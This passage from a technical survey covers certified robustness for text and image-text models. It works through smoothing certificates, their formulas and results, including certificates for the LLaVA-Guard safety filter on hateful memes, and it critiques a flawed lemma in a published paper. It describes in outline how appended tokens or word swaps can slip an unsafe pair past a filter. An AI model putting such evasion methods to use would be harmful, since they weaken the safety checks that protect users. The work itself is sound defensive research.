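2·(1 − p^r) < p_A − p_B,

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winner and its closest rival. The bound also covers inserted words, which the noise can delete, and removed words, which the noise could have deleted from the original.

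With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, a deletion rate of 80% certifies robustness to two edits, and a rate of 90% certifies robustness to four. At 90%, the radius rises to five if the attacker can only insert words and to 15 if the attacker can only remove them. Even with a unanimous vote, the radius for edits of any kind is no more than three at 80% and six at 90%. Larger radii require deleting more words, so the text must be long enough that what remains can still be classified. The table compares AG-News, whose texts average 38 words, with a spam-detection set of emails averaging 228 words.

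| Deletion rate | AG-News accuracy | AG-News median radius | Spam accuracy | Spam median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95.07% | 1 word | 98.49% | 1 word |
| 80% | 93.33% | 2 words | 97.81% | 3 words |
| 90% | 91.72% | 3 words | 97.81% | 6 words |
| 95% | 87.75% | 3 words | 97.81% | 10 words |
| 99% | 25.05% | 0 words | 84.19% | 25 words |

At 99%, the average AG-News text keeps less than half a word, and accuracy is the same as guessing among the four topics. The emails keep about two words each, which is often enough to recognise spam.

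Since long texts tolerate more deletion, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate with length so that longer texts keep roughly the same number of words. To keep about 22 words of a 400-word text, for example, it uses a rate of 94.5%. The proof is harder because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate, so the certification procedure checks every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements within the radius. Compared with a fixed rate, *AdaptDel* increased the average certified radius by more than 50% across four datasets and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

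A radius of two words covers any single character edit, because one character edit changes at most two words, as when it adds or removes a space. At the 80% rate, at least half of the AG-News texts had such a radius. Accuracy without edits is 93%, compared with 75% for LipsLev. Even if all the misclassified texts were in the certified half, about 43% of texts would be both correct and certified, compared with 38.80% for LipsLev. But each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong and needs 5,000 noisy copies of the text, which took about 2.4 seconds per text at the 90% rate.

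### Replaced and appended tokens

Other smoothing methods keep every position in the text and replace random tokens with either other vocabulary tokens or a mask symbol. Their certificates apply to a limited number of token replacements, so they can cover changing "cat" to "dog" but not inserting a word in the middle of the sentence. If the text is padded at the end, they can also cover appended tokens, because each one replaces a padding symbol.

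To compute a radius, the program has to find the worst model consistent with the votes. Among all models that output A on a share p_A of the original text's noisy copies, this is the one that outputs A least often on noisy copies of the altered text. It outputs A on the copies with the lowest likelihood ratio, which is a copy's probability under the altered text divided by its probability under the original. With Gaussian noise on images, the ratio varies continuously, so a cutoff on the ratio can make the share of A outputs exactly p_A. With text, many copies share the same ratio, so the cutoff may fall within a group of tied copies.

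For example, in a language with only four words, "cat", "dog", "car" and "sun", an attacker might change the original text "cat" to "dog". The noise keeps a word with probability 0.7 and changes it to each of the other three with probability 0.1.

| Noisy copy | Probability from "cat" | Probability from "dog" | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1/7 |
| "car" or "sun" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
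| "dog" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 |

Suppose p_A is 0.95. The worst model answers A on "cat", "car" and "sun", which make up 0.9 of the original's copies. The remaining 0.05 must come from "dog", which makes up 0.1, so the model answers A half the time on "dog". Under the altered text, A then gets 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.65 of the votes, which is a majority, so the certificate holds. If p_A is 0.8, the same steps give 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and there is no certificate. The smallest p_A that gives a certificate is about 0.93.

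Delattre and colleagues call this a fractional knapsack problem, after the puzzle of filling a bag with divisible goods. A real model that always gives the same answer to the same text could not split "dog" in half. Allowing the split can only lower the bound, so the bound stays valid, though it may be smaller than necessary.

Masking gives a particularly weak bound against appended tokens. Suppose the noise masks each position at the end of the text with probability β and the attacker has filled d of them. A noisy copy of the altered text can match one of the original only if the noise has masked all d positions, which happens with probability β^d. The other copies of the original, a share of 1 − β^d, can never come from the altered text. The worst model spends its A answers on those first, so the guaranteed share of A votes after the attack is only

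p_A − (1 − β^d),

or zero if this is negative. For β = 0.25 and three tokens, β^d is about 0.016. The model must therefore answer A on at least 98.4% of the original's noisy copies before the guarantee rises above zero, and even a unanimous vote guarantees only 1.6%.

The guarantee is weak partly because masking changes the original's empty positions. If the noise deletes the appended tokens instead, or if the mask is the same symbol as the padding, those positions stay the same in every copy of the original. The guarantee is then β^d·p_A, which for p_A = 0.9 and three tokens is about 1.4% instead of zero.

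Delattre and colleagues use random replacement for appended tokens because any noisy copy can then come from either text. By the knapsack calculation, this helps very little with a real vocabulary. In the four-word example, "dog" made up 10% of the original's noisy copies, but with CLIP's 49,408 tokens and β = 0.25, any particular wrong token appears in about five copies in a million. For three tokens and a p_A of 0.984, the guarantee is about one in a million instead of zero. Replacement is clearly better only when p_A is within about a millionth of 1, and establishing that would take millions of noisy copies.

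Neither kind of noise can therefore support a majority vote at β = 0.25. Delattre and colleagues get certificates at this rate because they use a far lower threshold. They smooth LLaVA-Guard, a model that judges whether a text and an image are safe together, and count an input as unsafe if the model judges more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies unsafe. On 100 unsafe examples for which at least one of their methods gave a certificate, text smoothing certified against an average of 3.26 appended tokens, or 1.02 tokens replaced anywhere in the text.

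They also limited the noise to the end of the text, since replacing a quarter of all tokens lowered accuracy from 100% to 32%. With noise only at the end, accuracy was 95%. Limiting the noise this way requires the system to know where the trusted text stops.

A majority vote needs β^d to be above one half, which for three tokens means a corruption rate of at least 79%. RanMASK, an earlier method that Huang and colleagues compared with CERT-ED, classified 93.91% of AG-News texts correctly with 80% of the words masked, and its median certified radius was two replaced words. Its certificate does not cover insertions, even of a single word.

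### Synonyms and word embeddings

Many attacks on text swap words for synonyms so that a reader notices nothing wrong. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) certifies against such swaps with noise that is more likely to pick close synonyms. It ranks each word's synonyms by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to the word's own. The noise replaces the word with one from this list, and each step down the list lowers a synonym's probability of being chosen by a factor of e^ω. Here ω is 5 divided by the number of synonyms on the list, so lists of 50, 100 and 250 words give 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02.

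The certified radius is

max{ log(p_A/p_B) / (2ω), −log(1 − p_A + p_B) / ω }.

Both terms follow from the shape of the noise. If an attacker moves the words by R steps in total, the probability of any noisy copy changes by a factor of at most e^(ωR). The first term comes from the case where the winner's share shrinks by that factor and the rival's grows by it. The winner then stays ahead as long as e^(2ωR) is below p_A/p_B. The second term comes from applying the factor to all the votes against the winner. Those votes grow to at most e^(ωR)·(1 − p_A), and the rival's share grows to at most e^(ωR)·p_B, so the winner stays ahead as long as e^(ωR)·(1 − p_A + p_B) is below 1.

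With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and lists of 50 synonyms, the terms are 11.0 and 16.1, so the radius is 16 steps. The attacker could replace one word with its 16th synonym or 16 words with their closest synonyms. Lists of 250 synonyms would give a radius of 80 for the same votes, although the heavier noise usually makes the votes less one-sided.

This radius is an ℓ1 norm of synonym ranks, not a distance between vectors. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as working in the space of word embeddings, but the embeddings only determine the order of the synonyms. In their example, a radius of 200 for a 50-word sentence means that the attacker can replace every word with any of its four closest synonyms.

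The argument also depends on how the lists for different words relate. After "good" becomes "excellent", the system receives only "excellent" and draws noise from that word's list. The factor e^(ωR) holds if this list is the one for "good" shifted by one step. But if it includes a word that the list for "good" lacks, some noisy copies of the altered text could never come from the original, and no finite factor applies. An operator would have to build the lists to prevent this.

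The table shows certified accuracy on AG-News with BERT, another language transformer, which classified 93.68% of the texts correctly without smoothing. SAFER and CISS are earlier methods for certifying word substitutions.

| Synonyms per word | Text-CRS | SAFER | CISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 85.6% |
| 100 | 92.0% | 89.2% | 86.8% |
| 250 | 91.2% | 87.2% | 85.6% |

Zhang and colleagues write that their method, Text-CRS, was the most accurate in every setting, but their results include two exceptions. In one, with BERT on film reviews and lists of 250, CISS reached 84.0% and Text-CRS 78.8%. These figures are also hard to compare with LipsLev's, because Zhang and colleagues count texts as certified without stating a minimum radius.

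A radius measured in synonym steps gives no guarantee against typos. "Cut" is not a synonym of "cat", so it has no rank on the list and lies outside every radius. Measuring distances between word vectors instead would not solve this, because a word's spelling has little to do with where its vector lies. To cover any one-letter change, the radius would have to reach the vector of every word or fragment that the change could produce. Inserting a word causes a further problem because it moves all later vectors to new positions in the sequence.

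Text-CRS certifies word insertions and deletions separately, in both cases by combining noise on the embeddings with random reordering. One radius limits the change to the embeddings, and another limits the total distance the words move. But *CERT-ED* (Huang et al.) shows in an appendix that these certificates don't guarantee safety against even one arbitrary insertion or deletion in texts of more than two words. For example, deleting the first token in a sequence of 77 moves the other 76 forward by one position each and moves the resulting gap 76 positions to the end. The total movement is 152, but the movement radius can never exceed 77.

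### Applying these methods to CLIP's text encoder

None of these experiments used CLIP's text encoder. Random deletion would be the easiest method to apply to it, because it works with any model and covers insertions as well as replacements. An image search system could make many shortened copies of a query by deleting random words, count how often each picture ranks first, and apply the CERT-ED formula to the counts. The text encoder would probably need fine-tuning on shortened captions, as RoBERTa did.

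However, CLIP's captions are short. At a deletion rate of 80%, a third of the noisy copies of "a photo of a cat" contain no words, and only a fifth of all copies keep the word "cat". Replacing "cat" with "dog" is a single word edit and should change the result, so more noisy copies or a better encoder would not help. A certificate for one arbitrary word edit is only possible if several words in the query indicate the same picture, as in "a ginger kitten asleep beside its mother cat".

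For a few character edits, an operator could instead test every possible variant. With an alphabet of 70 characters, about 2,300 texts are one edit away from "a photo of a cat". Encoding them all would show exactly which edits change the result for a given set of pictures, without smoothing or a Lipschitz bound. It would also give the largest distance one edit can move this caption's embedding, which can replace L_T in the margin formula for one edit. Two edits allow two to three million variants, which are feasible to test for a few important captions but not for every query.

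An encoder trained to resist character attacks, like the one in *Robustness in Both Domains*, should pass this test more often than the original CLIP. The operator would have to leave out edits that should change the result, such as changing "cat" to "bat".

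## Certifying image and text changes together

An image and a caption can be harmless separately but harmful together. Delattre and colleagues illustrate this with a meme captioned "Look how many people love you", words that are kind over a picture of a cheering crowd but cruel over one of an empty desert. LLaVA-Guard, the safety classifier from the previous section, classifies the meme's picture and words as safe individually but unsafe in combination. A filter that checked each input separately would let the meme through.

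A certificate for such a decision has to cover both inputs. Smoothing only the picture keeps the text fixed, so if the model answers "unsafe" for 95% of the noisy pictures, that figure holds only for that text. If an attacker changes a word, the model might judge every noisy copy safe, and votes collected with the old text can't rule this out. Delattre and colleagues note that replacing "love" with "hate" can flip the decision for this meme. Similarly, a certificate for the text alone doesn't cover changes to the picture.

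### Voting on random parts of both inputs

In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced what they describe as the first certified defence for multimodal models. They treat each input as a collection of elements, such as pixels or audio frames. The defence draws k₁ of the n₁ elements of the first input and k₂ of the n₂ elements of the second at random, discards the rest and classifies what remains. It repeats this many times and returns the most common prediction. The attacker may change up to r₁ elements of the first input and r₂ of the second, each by any amount.

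The attack has no effect on a sample that contains none of the changed elements. The probability of drawing such a sample is

s = [C(n₁ − r₁, k₁) / C(n₁, k₁)] · [C(n₂ − r₂, k₂) / C(n₂, k₂)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. The attack can therefore change any class's vote share by at most 1 − s. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the answer is safe while 2·(1 − s) is no larger than the winner's lead in vote share, which is the same kind of condition as for random word deletion.

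Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on RAVDESS, a set of recordings in which actors express emotions. The model names the emotion from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each sample keeps 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames. If the attacker changes eight video frames and eight audio frames, s is about 0.61, so the winning emotion must lead by 78 percentage points. Against this attack, MMCert certified correct answers for more than 40% of the recordings. Randomized ablation, an earlier method designed for single inputs, certified none.

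The difference comes from how the two methods sample. Randomized ablation pools all the elements and keeps 3,000, on average about four video frames and 2,996 audio frames. That is about three times as much audio as MMCert keeps, so changed audio frames enter the samples more often and the required lead rises to 92 points. Wang and colleagues draw 100 samples per recording, and even a unanimous vote of 100 can't establish a lead above about 87 points at their confidence level.

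With ten changed frames of each kind, MMCert requires a lead of 93 points, and its certified accuracy was zero. Certified accuracy stayed above 40% when the attacker was limited to adding ten frames of each kind, and above 60% when the attacker was limited to deleting ten of each. More samples would help a little, but with these settings no vote can certify more than 11 changed frames of each kind. Eight audio frames are only 0.01% of the soundtrack, so the certificate does not cover faint noise added to the whole recording.

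The other test was road segmentation on the KITTI Road dataset, where a model uses a colour photograph and a depth image to label each pixel as free road or not. Each sample kept 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels out of 465,750 in each image. Wang and colleagues certify each pixel's label separately, with a statistical correction that keeps the chance of any false certificate in an image to at most 0.1%. MMCert had higher certified pixel accuracy than randomized ablation at every combination of budgets they tried. When the attacker could change more depth pixels than colour pixels, keeping a smaller share of the depth pixels helped. By the formula, these settings can certify against at most about 32 changed pixels in each image.

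MMCert works poorly on the memes. Delattre and colleagues applied its sampling to about 100 of them. When they kept half of the words and half of the image patches, LLaVA-Guard classified only 12% of the samples as unsafe on average. When they kept a fifth of each, the share was 5.6%. They could not certify any of the memes, even when they kept the whole image and a fifth of the text, or the whole text and a fifth of the image.

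They report that no meme exceeded their certification threshold. That threshold can't be the 0.0046% they use for their own method, because the averages are far above it. Their conclusion still holds for a typical meme, because if each sample keeps half the words, changing one word can affect half the samples, but an attacker needs to affect only 12% to remove every "unsafe" vote.

Random sampling suits emotion recognition because many frames show the same face, but a meme's meaning may depend on one word and one part of the picture. If each independently has a 50% chance of staying in the sample, both stay in only a quarter of the samples.

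### Adding noise to both inputs

Adding noise can leave more of each input recognisable, and it leads to a simple formula when both inputs are continuous. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certify systems that detect the car ahead from a camera image and a LiDAR (laser distance) scan. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_x to the image and σ_p to the scan. Changes of ℓ2 length M_x and M_p then count as a single change of √(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²) standard deviations. The certificate guarantees that the system still detects the car when it turns or shifts within a given range, and limits the error in its predicted position and size. This guarantee relies on an assumption about how sensor data change between closely spaced positions, which the researchers checked only empirically.

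*Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (2024) defines *knowledge continuity* as a limit on how much a model's loss changes, on average, relative to the distance between its internal representations of two inputs. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and covers changes to those representations. An operator can't use it to derive a budget of d tokens and an image distance ε, and rare failures are still possible because the limit applies only to an average.

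Delattre and colleagues provide such a budget with hybrid randomized smoothing. They add Gaussian noise to the image and independently replace random tokens in the text. LLaVA-Guard classifies each noisy pair, and the system flags the original pair if the share of "unsafe" results exceeds a threshold τ.

### Why two separate radii do not combine

Suppose a text is one word, either "love" or "hate". The text noise keeps the word with probability 0.7 and swaps it with probability 0.3. The image noise has σ = 1, and the model answers "unsafe" for 95% of noisy pairs. The system uses a majority vote, so τ is 0.5.

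If only the image changes, the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.95), or 1.64. If only the word changes from "love" to "hate", the knapsack calculation from the previous section guarantees that at least 88% of noisy pairs are still classified as "unsafe". So neither an image change of 1.5 nor the word swap can change the decision on its own. If an attacker makes both changes, the guaranteed share is 47%, which is less than half, so some model that fits the observed votes would change its decision.

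As before, the worst-case model outputs "unsafe" on the noisy inputs with the lowest likelihood ratio. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, the ratio for a pair is the text's ratio multiplied by the picture's. The text ratio is 3/7 for "love" and 7/3 for "hate", so the worst-case model uses a different cutoff on the picture for each word. Two separate certificates don't account for this model, because one cutoff for texts and another for pictures can't describe it.

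Delattre and colleagues prove this in general and give a counterexample with two texts whose ratios are 1 and a large number M. Two probability distributions over two texts can't have those ratios, because the second distribution would add up to more than 1. The argument does work when one ratio is below 1 and the other is above 1, as in the earlier example.

The Lipschitz certificate for a dual encoder avoids this difficulty by adding a bound on the effect of the image change to a bound on the effect of the text edits. The sum is valid because the Lipschitz bound for an edit is the same however the attacker has changed the image, whereas with smoothing, the number of votes an edit can remove depends on how many are left.

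A program can still chain smoothing certificates if it starts the second calculation from the worst result of the first. In the example, at least 88% of the votes remain after the word swap, and Φ⁻¹(0.88) gives an image radius of about 1.19. Starting with the image change instead gives a radius of only 0.85. Both results are valid as long as the votes come from copies with noise on both inputs. The joint calculation by Delattre and colleagues gives 1.41 because it uses one worst-case model for the whole attack, while chaining allows a different one for each step.

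### Computing the joint certificate

Adding Gaussian noise to the image also removes the tied likelihood ratios that complicate text certificates. Two noisy image-text pairs have the same ratio with probability zero, so a single cutoff t on the ratio always selects a set with exactly the required probability.

For a given altered text and an image change of length ε, let γ(z) be the likelihood ratio of the noisy text z. The share of the original's noisy pairs below the cutoff is

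F(t) = Σ P(z | original text) · Φ( ε/(2σ) + (σ/ε)·log(t/γ(z)) ),

where the sum runs over all noisy texts. The share of the altered pair's noisy copies below the same cutoff is

V = Σ P(z | altered text) · Φ( −ε/(2σ) + (σ/ε)·log(t/γ(z)) ).

The program certifies a budget (d, ε) in six steps:

1. Draw noisy pairs, usually 10,000, and compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, the share that the model judges unsafe.
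2. List the texts that the attacker can reach with d changes. With random replacement or masking, the result depends only on the number of changed tokens, so one representative text is enough.
3. For each text on the list, find the cutoff t at which F(t) equals the bound on p_A. F rises steadily with t, so the program can narrow down the answer by repeatedly halving an interval.
4. Use this cutoff to compute V, the smallest possible share of "unsafe" answers after the attack.
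5. Keep the lowest V over all the texts.
6. Certify the budget if this value is above τ.

V never increases as ε grows, so the program can find the largest certified ε for each d by the same halving method. Delattre and colleagues also round every numerical error in the safe direction. The result reduces to the usual Gaussian certificate when only the image changes, and to the knapsack bound when only the text changes.

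With masking noise, the formula becomes short enough to show how the two budgets interact. If the noise masks each token with probability β, the guaranteed share is

β^d · Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ ), with q = (p_A − (1 − β^d)) / β^d.

There is no guarantee if q is zero or negative. Random replacement gives nearly the same values when the vocabulary is large. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, prove for text alone that the two bounds converge as the vocabulary grows.

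The table applies the masking formula to a pair with p_A = 0.99, β = 0.25 and σ = 1. It compares a majority vote with the threshold Delattre and colleagues use, 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ (0.0046%).

| Appended tokens | Image radius, τ = 0.0046% | Image radius, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.24 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 5.31 | None |
| 2 | 4.17 | None |
| 3 | 2.40 | None |
| 4 | None | None |

Each extra token reduces the image radius by more than the last, whereas every edit uses the same amount of the Lipschitz budget. Under a majority vote, appending a single token leaves no certificate, as with text noise alone.

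### Results on hateful memes

Delattre and colleagues built their test set from Hateful Memes, a public dataset. They discarded memes whose text LLaVA-Guard classified as unsafe by itself, then used an image-editing model to remove the words from the remaining pictures. They kept the 400 memes whose picture was safe alone but unsafe with its text. The averages below cover 100 memes for which at least one of their methods gave a certificate. The attacker may append tokens to the text and change the picture. A denoiser cleans each noisy picture before LLaVA-Guard classifies it.

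| Noise | Average image radius | Average number of appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 (with one appended token) | 3.07 |

In slides for the ICML 2026 conference, Delattre and colleagues conclude that the joint certificate loses little compared with either separate one. The last row does not describe a single budget, though, because the radius of 3.76 applies to one appended token. In another test with σ = 1, the largest text budget also averaged 3.07, and the image radius at that budget averaged 3.21.

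The drop from 3.99 to 3.76 is also smaller than the theorem implies for the same votes. With β = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, one appended token lowers a meme's image radius by at least about 0.75σ. If both averages covered the same memes with similar vote shares, they would differ by more than 0.23. The drop may be this small because each average includes only the memes its own method certified, which would leave out those that lost their certificate altogether.

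Certified accuracy fell quickly with longer suffixes. At an image distance of 0.5 and three appended tokens, it was 38% with σ = 0.5 and 36% with σ = 1. Even for tiny image changes, it was almost zero at five tokens with σ = 0.5 and above three tokens with σ = 1. The masking formula suggests that this is because a five-token certificate allows at most two of the 10,000 noisy copies to receive the answer "safe". Six tokens cannot be certified with that many copies, even if the vote is unanimous. Delattre and colleagues mention some certificates for up to seven tokens, which would need more copies or a higher β.

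A higher β certifies longer suffixes on fewer memes. With β = 0.1, 82% of the memes had a certificate, with an average budget of 2.29 tokens. With β = 0.5, 59% had one, with an average budget of 4.00 tokens. All the percentages in this comparison are multiples of 1/17, so it may have covered as few as 17 memes.

If the attacker can replace tokens anywhere in the text, the joint certificates covered an average of only 0.33 replaced tokens, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone. The joint method therefore gave most memes no guarantee against even one replaced token. A better proof would not help for a meme like "Look how many people love you", because changing one word can change the model's answer.

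Delattre and colleagues also ran the method on MM-SafetyBench, a set of 1,680 image-text pairs for testing safety. Just 7.5% of the pairs were unsafe only when the image and text were combined. For these, the average certified budget was 3.62 tokens and the average image radius was 3.37, close to the results for the memes.

On an H100 graphics card, the joint certificate took about 500 seconds per input, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. Running LLaVA-Guard took most of that time, and computing the formulas took less than a second. The joint method also covers several text budgets instead of one. A faster version took 44 seconds, but it reduced the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average text budget from 1.48 tokens to 1.23.

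### The effect of a very low threshold

These radii depend heavily on τ. For image changes alone, the certified radius is

σ·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

Φ⁻¹(τ) is zero under a majority vote and about −3.91 for τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so using this τ adds 3.91σ to the radius. The experiments use σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. The average radius of 3.99 must come from σ = 1, because 10,000 unanimous votes with σ = 0.5 give a radius of only 3.61. Under a majority vote, a meme with this average radius would instead have a radius of about 0.08.

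The next table shows what that meme's image radius would be at other thresholds. The last column comes from Chen and colleagues, who first used the threshold of 0.0046%. It shows the average number of replaced tokens they could certify for harmful text requests with 10% of tokens masked.

| Threshold τ | Image radius of the average meme | Replaced tokens in harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0046% | 3.99 | 1.64 |
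| 0.01% | 3.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.1% | 3.17 | 1.15 |
| 1% | 2.40 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 1.36 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.00 |

By Delattre and colleagues' formula, four "unsafe" answers among 10,000 noisy copies are enough for a positive image radius. The low threshold therefore doesn't demand high confidence in the "unsafe" answer, although they argue that it does. They also call the threshold conservative, which is true only in the sense that the filter flags a pair on slight evidence of harm.

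Their test with a deliberate attack illustrates the difference. For 20 examples, they searched for changes within the certified budget that would make as many noisy copies as possible look safe. They report a figure of about 74%, rising to 90% with four more tokens than certified. They describe this figure in two conflicting ways, and it fits the certificates only if it means the average share of noisy copies judged safe. On that reading, the certificates held, because more than 0.0046% of copies were still judged unsafe, but a filter using a majority vote would often have let the altered memes through. The search used 1,000 copies per estimate, too few to distinguish a share of 0.0046% from zero.

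The low threshold may also cause many false alarms. The filter flags any harmless pair that LLaVA-Guard labels "unsafe" on more than about one noisy copy in 22,000, and the random tokens and image noise create many chances for such errors. To show with 99% confidence that a pair's rate of "unsafe" outputs is below the threshold, an operator would need about 100,000 noisy copies without a single "unsafe" output. This would take about 26 minutes per pair at the speed of the image-only runs.

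Delattre and colleagues do not report how many harmless image-text pairs their filter flags. Their appendix gives an accuracy of 91% with σ = 1 and a quarter of the suffix tokens replaced, but apparently only for unsafe memes. A filter that flagged everything would score 100% on that test. They did check that Gaussian noise alone does not make LLaVA-Guard output "unsafe".

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold for text-only safety detectors, using harmless questions from a chatbot benchmark. They drew 100,000 noisy copies of each question. If no copy triggers the detector, the 99% upper confidence bound on the true share of noisy copies that trigger it is 0.0046%. They caution that because they chose the threshold on these same questions, the result does not establish a zero false-alarm rate for other harmless requests. It is even weaker evidence about a different model that also receives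 noisy images.

Some false alarms are unavoidable when the certified budget allows enough changes to remove the harm from a request. Chen and colleagues estimated that an attacker could change an average of 2.12 tokens in a harmful request before its harmful meaning might disappear. When they used GPT-4o to restore masked words before the safety check, the average certified budget was 2.76. For at least some requests, the certificate therefore guaranteed that the detector would flag versions that were, by their estimate, no longer harmful. Appended text can have the same effect, as when someone adds "Do not answer this" to a dangerous question.

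## Does theory show that images are less robust than text?

A joint certificate keeps the text and image budgets separate, so it doesn't show which input is easier to attack. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who did not develop MMCert, claim to prove in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* that images are easier to attack. Their corollary states that, for generative vision-language models, if the text encoder is L-Lipschitz with L ≥ 1, the certified radius is smaller for image changes than for text changes. The version published at NeurIPS 2025, *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, keeps the corollary unchanged. The proof contains a false lemma and a reversed inequality, so the corollary does not follow.

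### The argument

Wang and colleagues consider only the first token of the model's answer, which turns the output into a choice among classes. As before, p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winning class and its closest rival under random noise. The argument has four premises:

1. With Gaussian noise on the image, the certified radius is R_i = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).
2. With staircase noise on the words, which favours close synonyms, the certified radius is the one from Text-CRS, R_t = max{ log(p_A/p_B)/(2ω), −log(1 − p_A + p_B)/ω }.
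3. For the same vote shares, R_i is smaller than R_t. This is Lemma 1 in the appendix.
4. Going from the image embedding back to the picture can't enlarge the radius, because the encoder has a Lipschitz constant L ≥ 1.

If all four conditions hold, the image radius is at most R_i and therefore below R_t. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's output is more sensitive to visual changes than to synonym swaps.

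The two formulas come from earlier work and are sound under their own conditions; the errors are in the other two premises. The Gaussian radius is usually an ℓ2 radius, while the corollary uses ℓ1, but the same number is valid for both because a change's ℓ1 length is never smaller than its ℓ2 length. The text formula needs compatible synonym lists, as explained in the earlier section on text.

### The comparison of the two formulas

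The paper allows any ω from 0 to 1 and any σ. The table gives both radii for ω = 1 and two values of σ.

| Vote shares (p_A, p_B) | Text radius, ω = 1 | Image radius, σ = 1 | Image radius, σ = √2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.28 | 1.81 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.253 | 0.358 |
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.896 | 0.767 | 1.085 |

With σ = 1 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the image radius is smaller, as the lemma states. But shares of 0.6 and 0.4 also meet its conditions, and there the image radius is larger, so the lemma is false. With two classes and σ = ω = 1, it fails whenever the winning class has less than about 72.5% of the votes.

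The proof does not cover these cases, partly because it lets p_A approach 1, a limit outside the range of vote shares stated for the lemma. Near that limit, the text radius is larger because the logarithm in R_t grows faster than Φ⁻¹, but this doesn't show which radius is larger at a vote share of 60%. Wang and colleagues also state that the second term in R_t is always larger than the first, but for vote shares of 0.6 and 0.1, the second term is 0.693 and the first is 0.896.

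Either radius can be the smaller one, whatever the vote shares, because R_i is proportional to σ and R_t to 1/ω. The image radius is smaller only if the product σω is below a threshold that depends on the votes. The threshold is 1.26 for shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.88 for shares of 0.6 and 0.4. With 100,000 noisy copies and the usual assumption that one rival gets all the remaining votes, the text radius is larger for every possible certificate if σω is below about 0.8, and the image radius is always larger if σω is above about 2.3. The paper doesn't fix σω, so its assumptions allow either result.

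One way to fix it is to give both kinds of noise the same standard deviation. The probability of staircase noise falls by the same factor with every step, so the noise approaches a Laplace distribution when there are many substitutions. Wang and colleagues write that it approaches a Gaussian, which has a flatter peak and lighter tails. A Laplace distribution with scale 1/ω has a standard deviation of √2/ω, so ω = 1 corresponds to σ = √2. The last column of the table uses this value, and the image radius there is larger in every row.

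The formulas differ because they use different noise, and neither kind of noise is specific to images or text. For word insertions, Zhang and colleagues' Text-CRS adds Gaussian noise to the word embeddings, and the radius they prove for the change to the embeddings has the same formula as R_i. Laplace noise also works on pixels. If each colour value gets Laplace noise with scale 1/ω, an image change of ℓ1 length R alters the probability density of any noisy copy by a factor of at most e^(ωR). The derivation of R_t requires only this bound, so R_t is a valid radius for images too. If the words got Gaussian noise and the pixels got Laplace noise, the lemma's reasoning would imply that text has the smaller radius.

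The lemma also uses the same p_A and p_B in both formulas. For a real model, they are measured once with noise on the image and again with noise on the text, and the results can differ. The winning class might get 99% of the votes under image noise and 70% under synonym noise. With two classes and σ = ω = 1, the image radius would then be 2.33 and the text radius 0.51. The model affects the formulas only through these vote shares, so by assuming they are equal, the lemma compares two noise distributions and leaves out any difference in how the model treats images and text.

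### The Lipschitz step

The corollary assumes that the text encoder is L-Lipschitz with L ≥ 1, but the proof uses this assumption for the image encoder. This might be a slip, so we will suppose that both encoders satisfy it.

If L is only an upper bound, the condition L ≥ 1 rules out no Lipschitz encoder, because an encoder that never stretches a change by more than 0.1 also never stretches it by more than 1. The condition is little more informative if L is the exact Lipschitz constant. A developer could multiply the encoder's output by 100 and have the decoder divide it by 100, which would make L 100 times larger without changing any of the model's answers.

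An upper limit L on how much the encoder stretches distances also gives the opposite inequality from the one the proof needs. Suppose the answer stays the same for every embedding within a distance R of the original. Any image within R/L of the original has an embedding within R, so it gets the same answer. The radius around the image is therefore at least R/L and may be far larger, but the proof needs it to be at most R/L. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) uses the correct direction for a classifier with noise on the encoder's output. It divides the certified radius in embedding space by L to get a guaranteed radius for the image. Every layer of its encoder preserves length, so L is 1 and the full radius carries over.

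A one-dimensional encoder shows the error. Let h(x) = 0.1x, and suppose the answer changes when the embedding moves by 0.5, which requires the input to move by 5. Since h satisfies the Lipschitz bound with L = 1, the proof's inequality would limit the input radius to 0.5, when it is actually 5. The correct inequality guarantees only that the radius is at least 0.5.

Wang and colleagues could avoid this step by adding the noise directly to the pixels, as ordinary image smoothing does. R_i would then already be a radius around the image. The corollary would depend entirely on the lemma, which fails for the reasons above.

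Lipschitz constants can support a valid comparison of certificates when each input has its own constant, as with the audio and video classifiers described earlier. For a similar design, *SAGG* (2026) divides the margin by 2L, where L is the bound for the modality under attack. With a margin of 0.6 and bounds of 3 for images and 1 for text, the radii are 0.1 for images and 0.3 for text. The image radius is smaller because the image bound is larger, and an assumption about the text encoder alone could not establish this.

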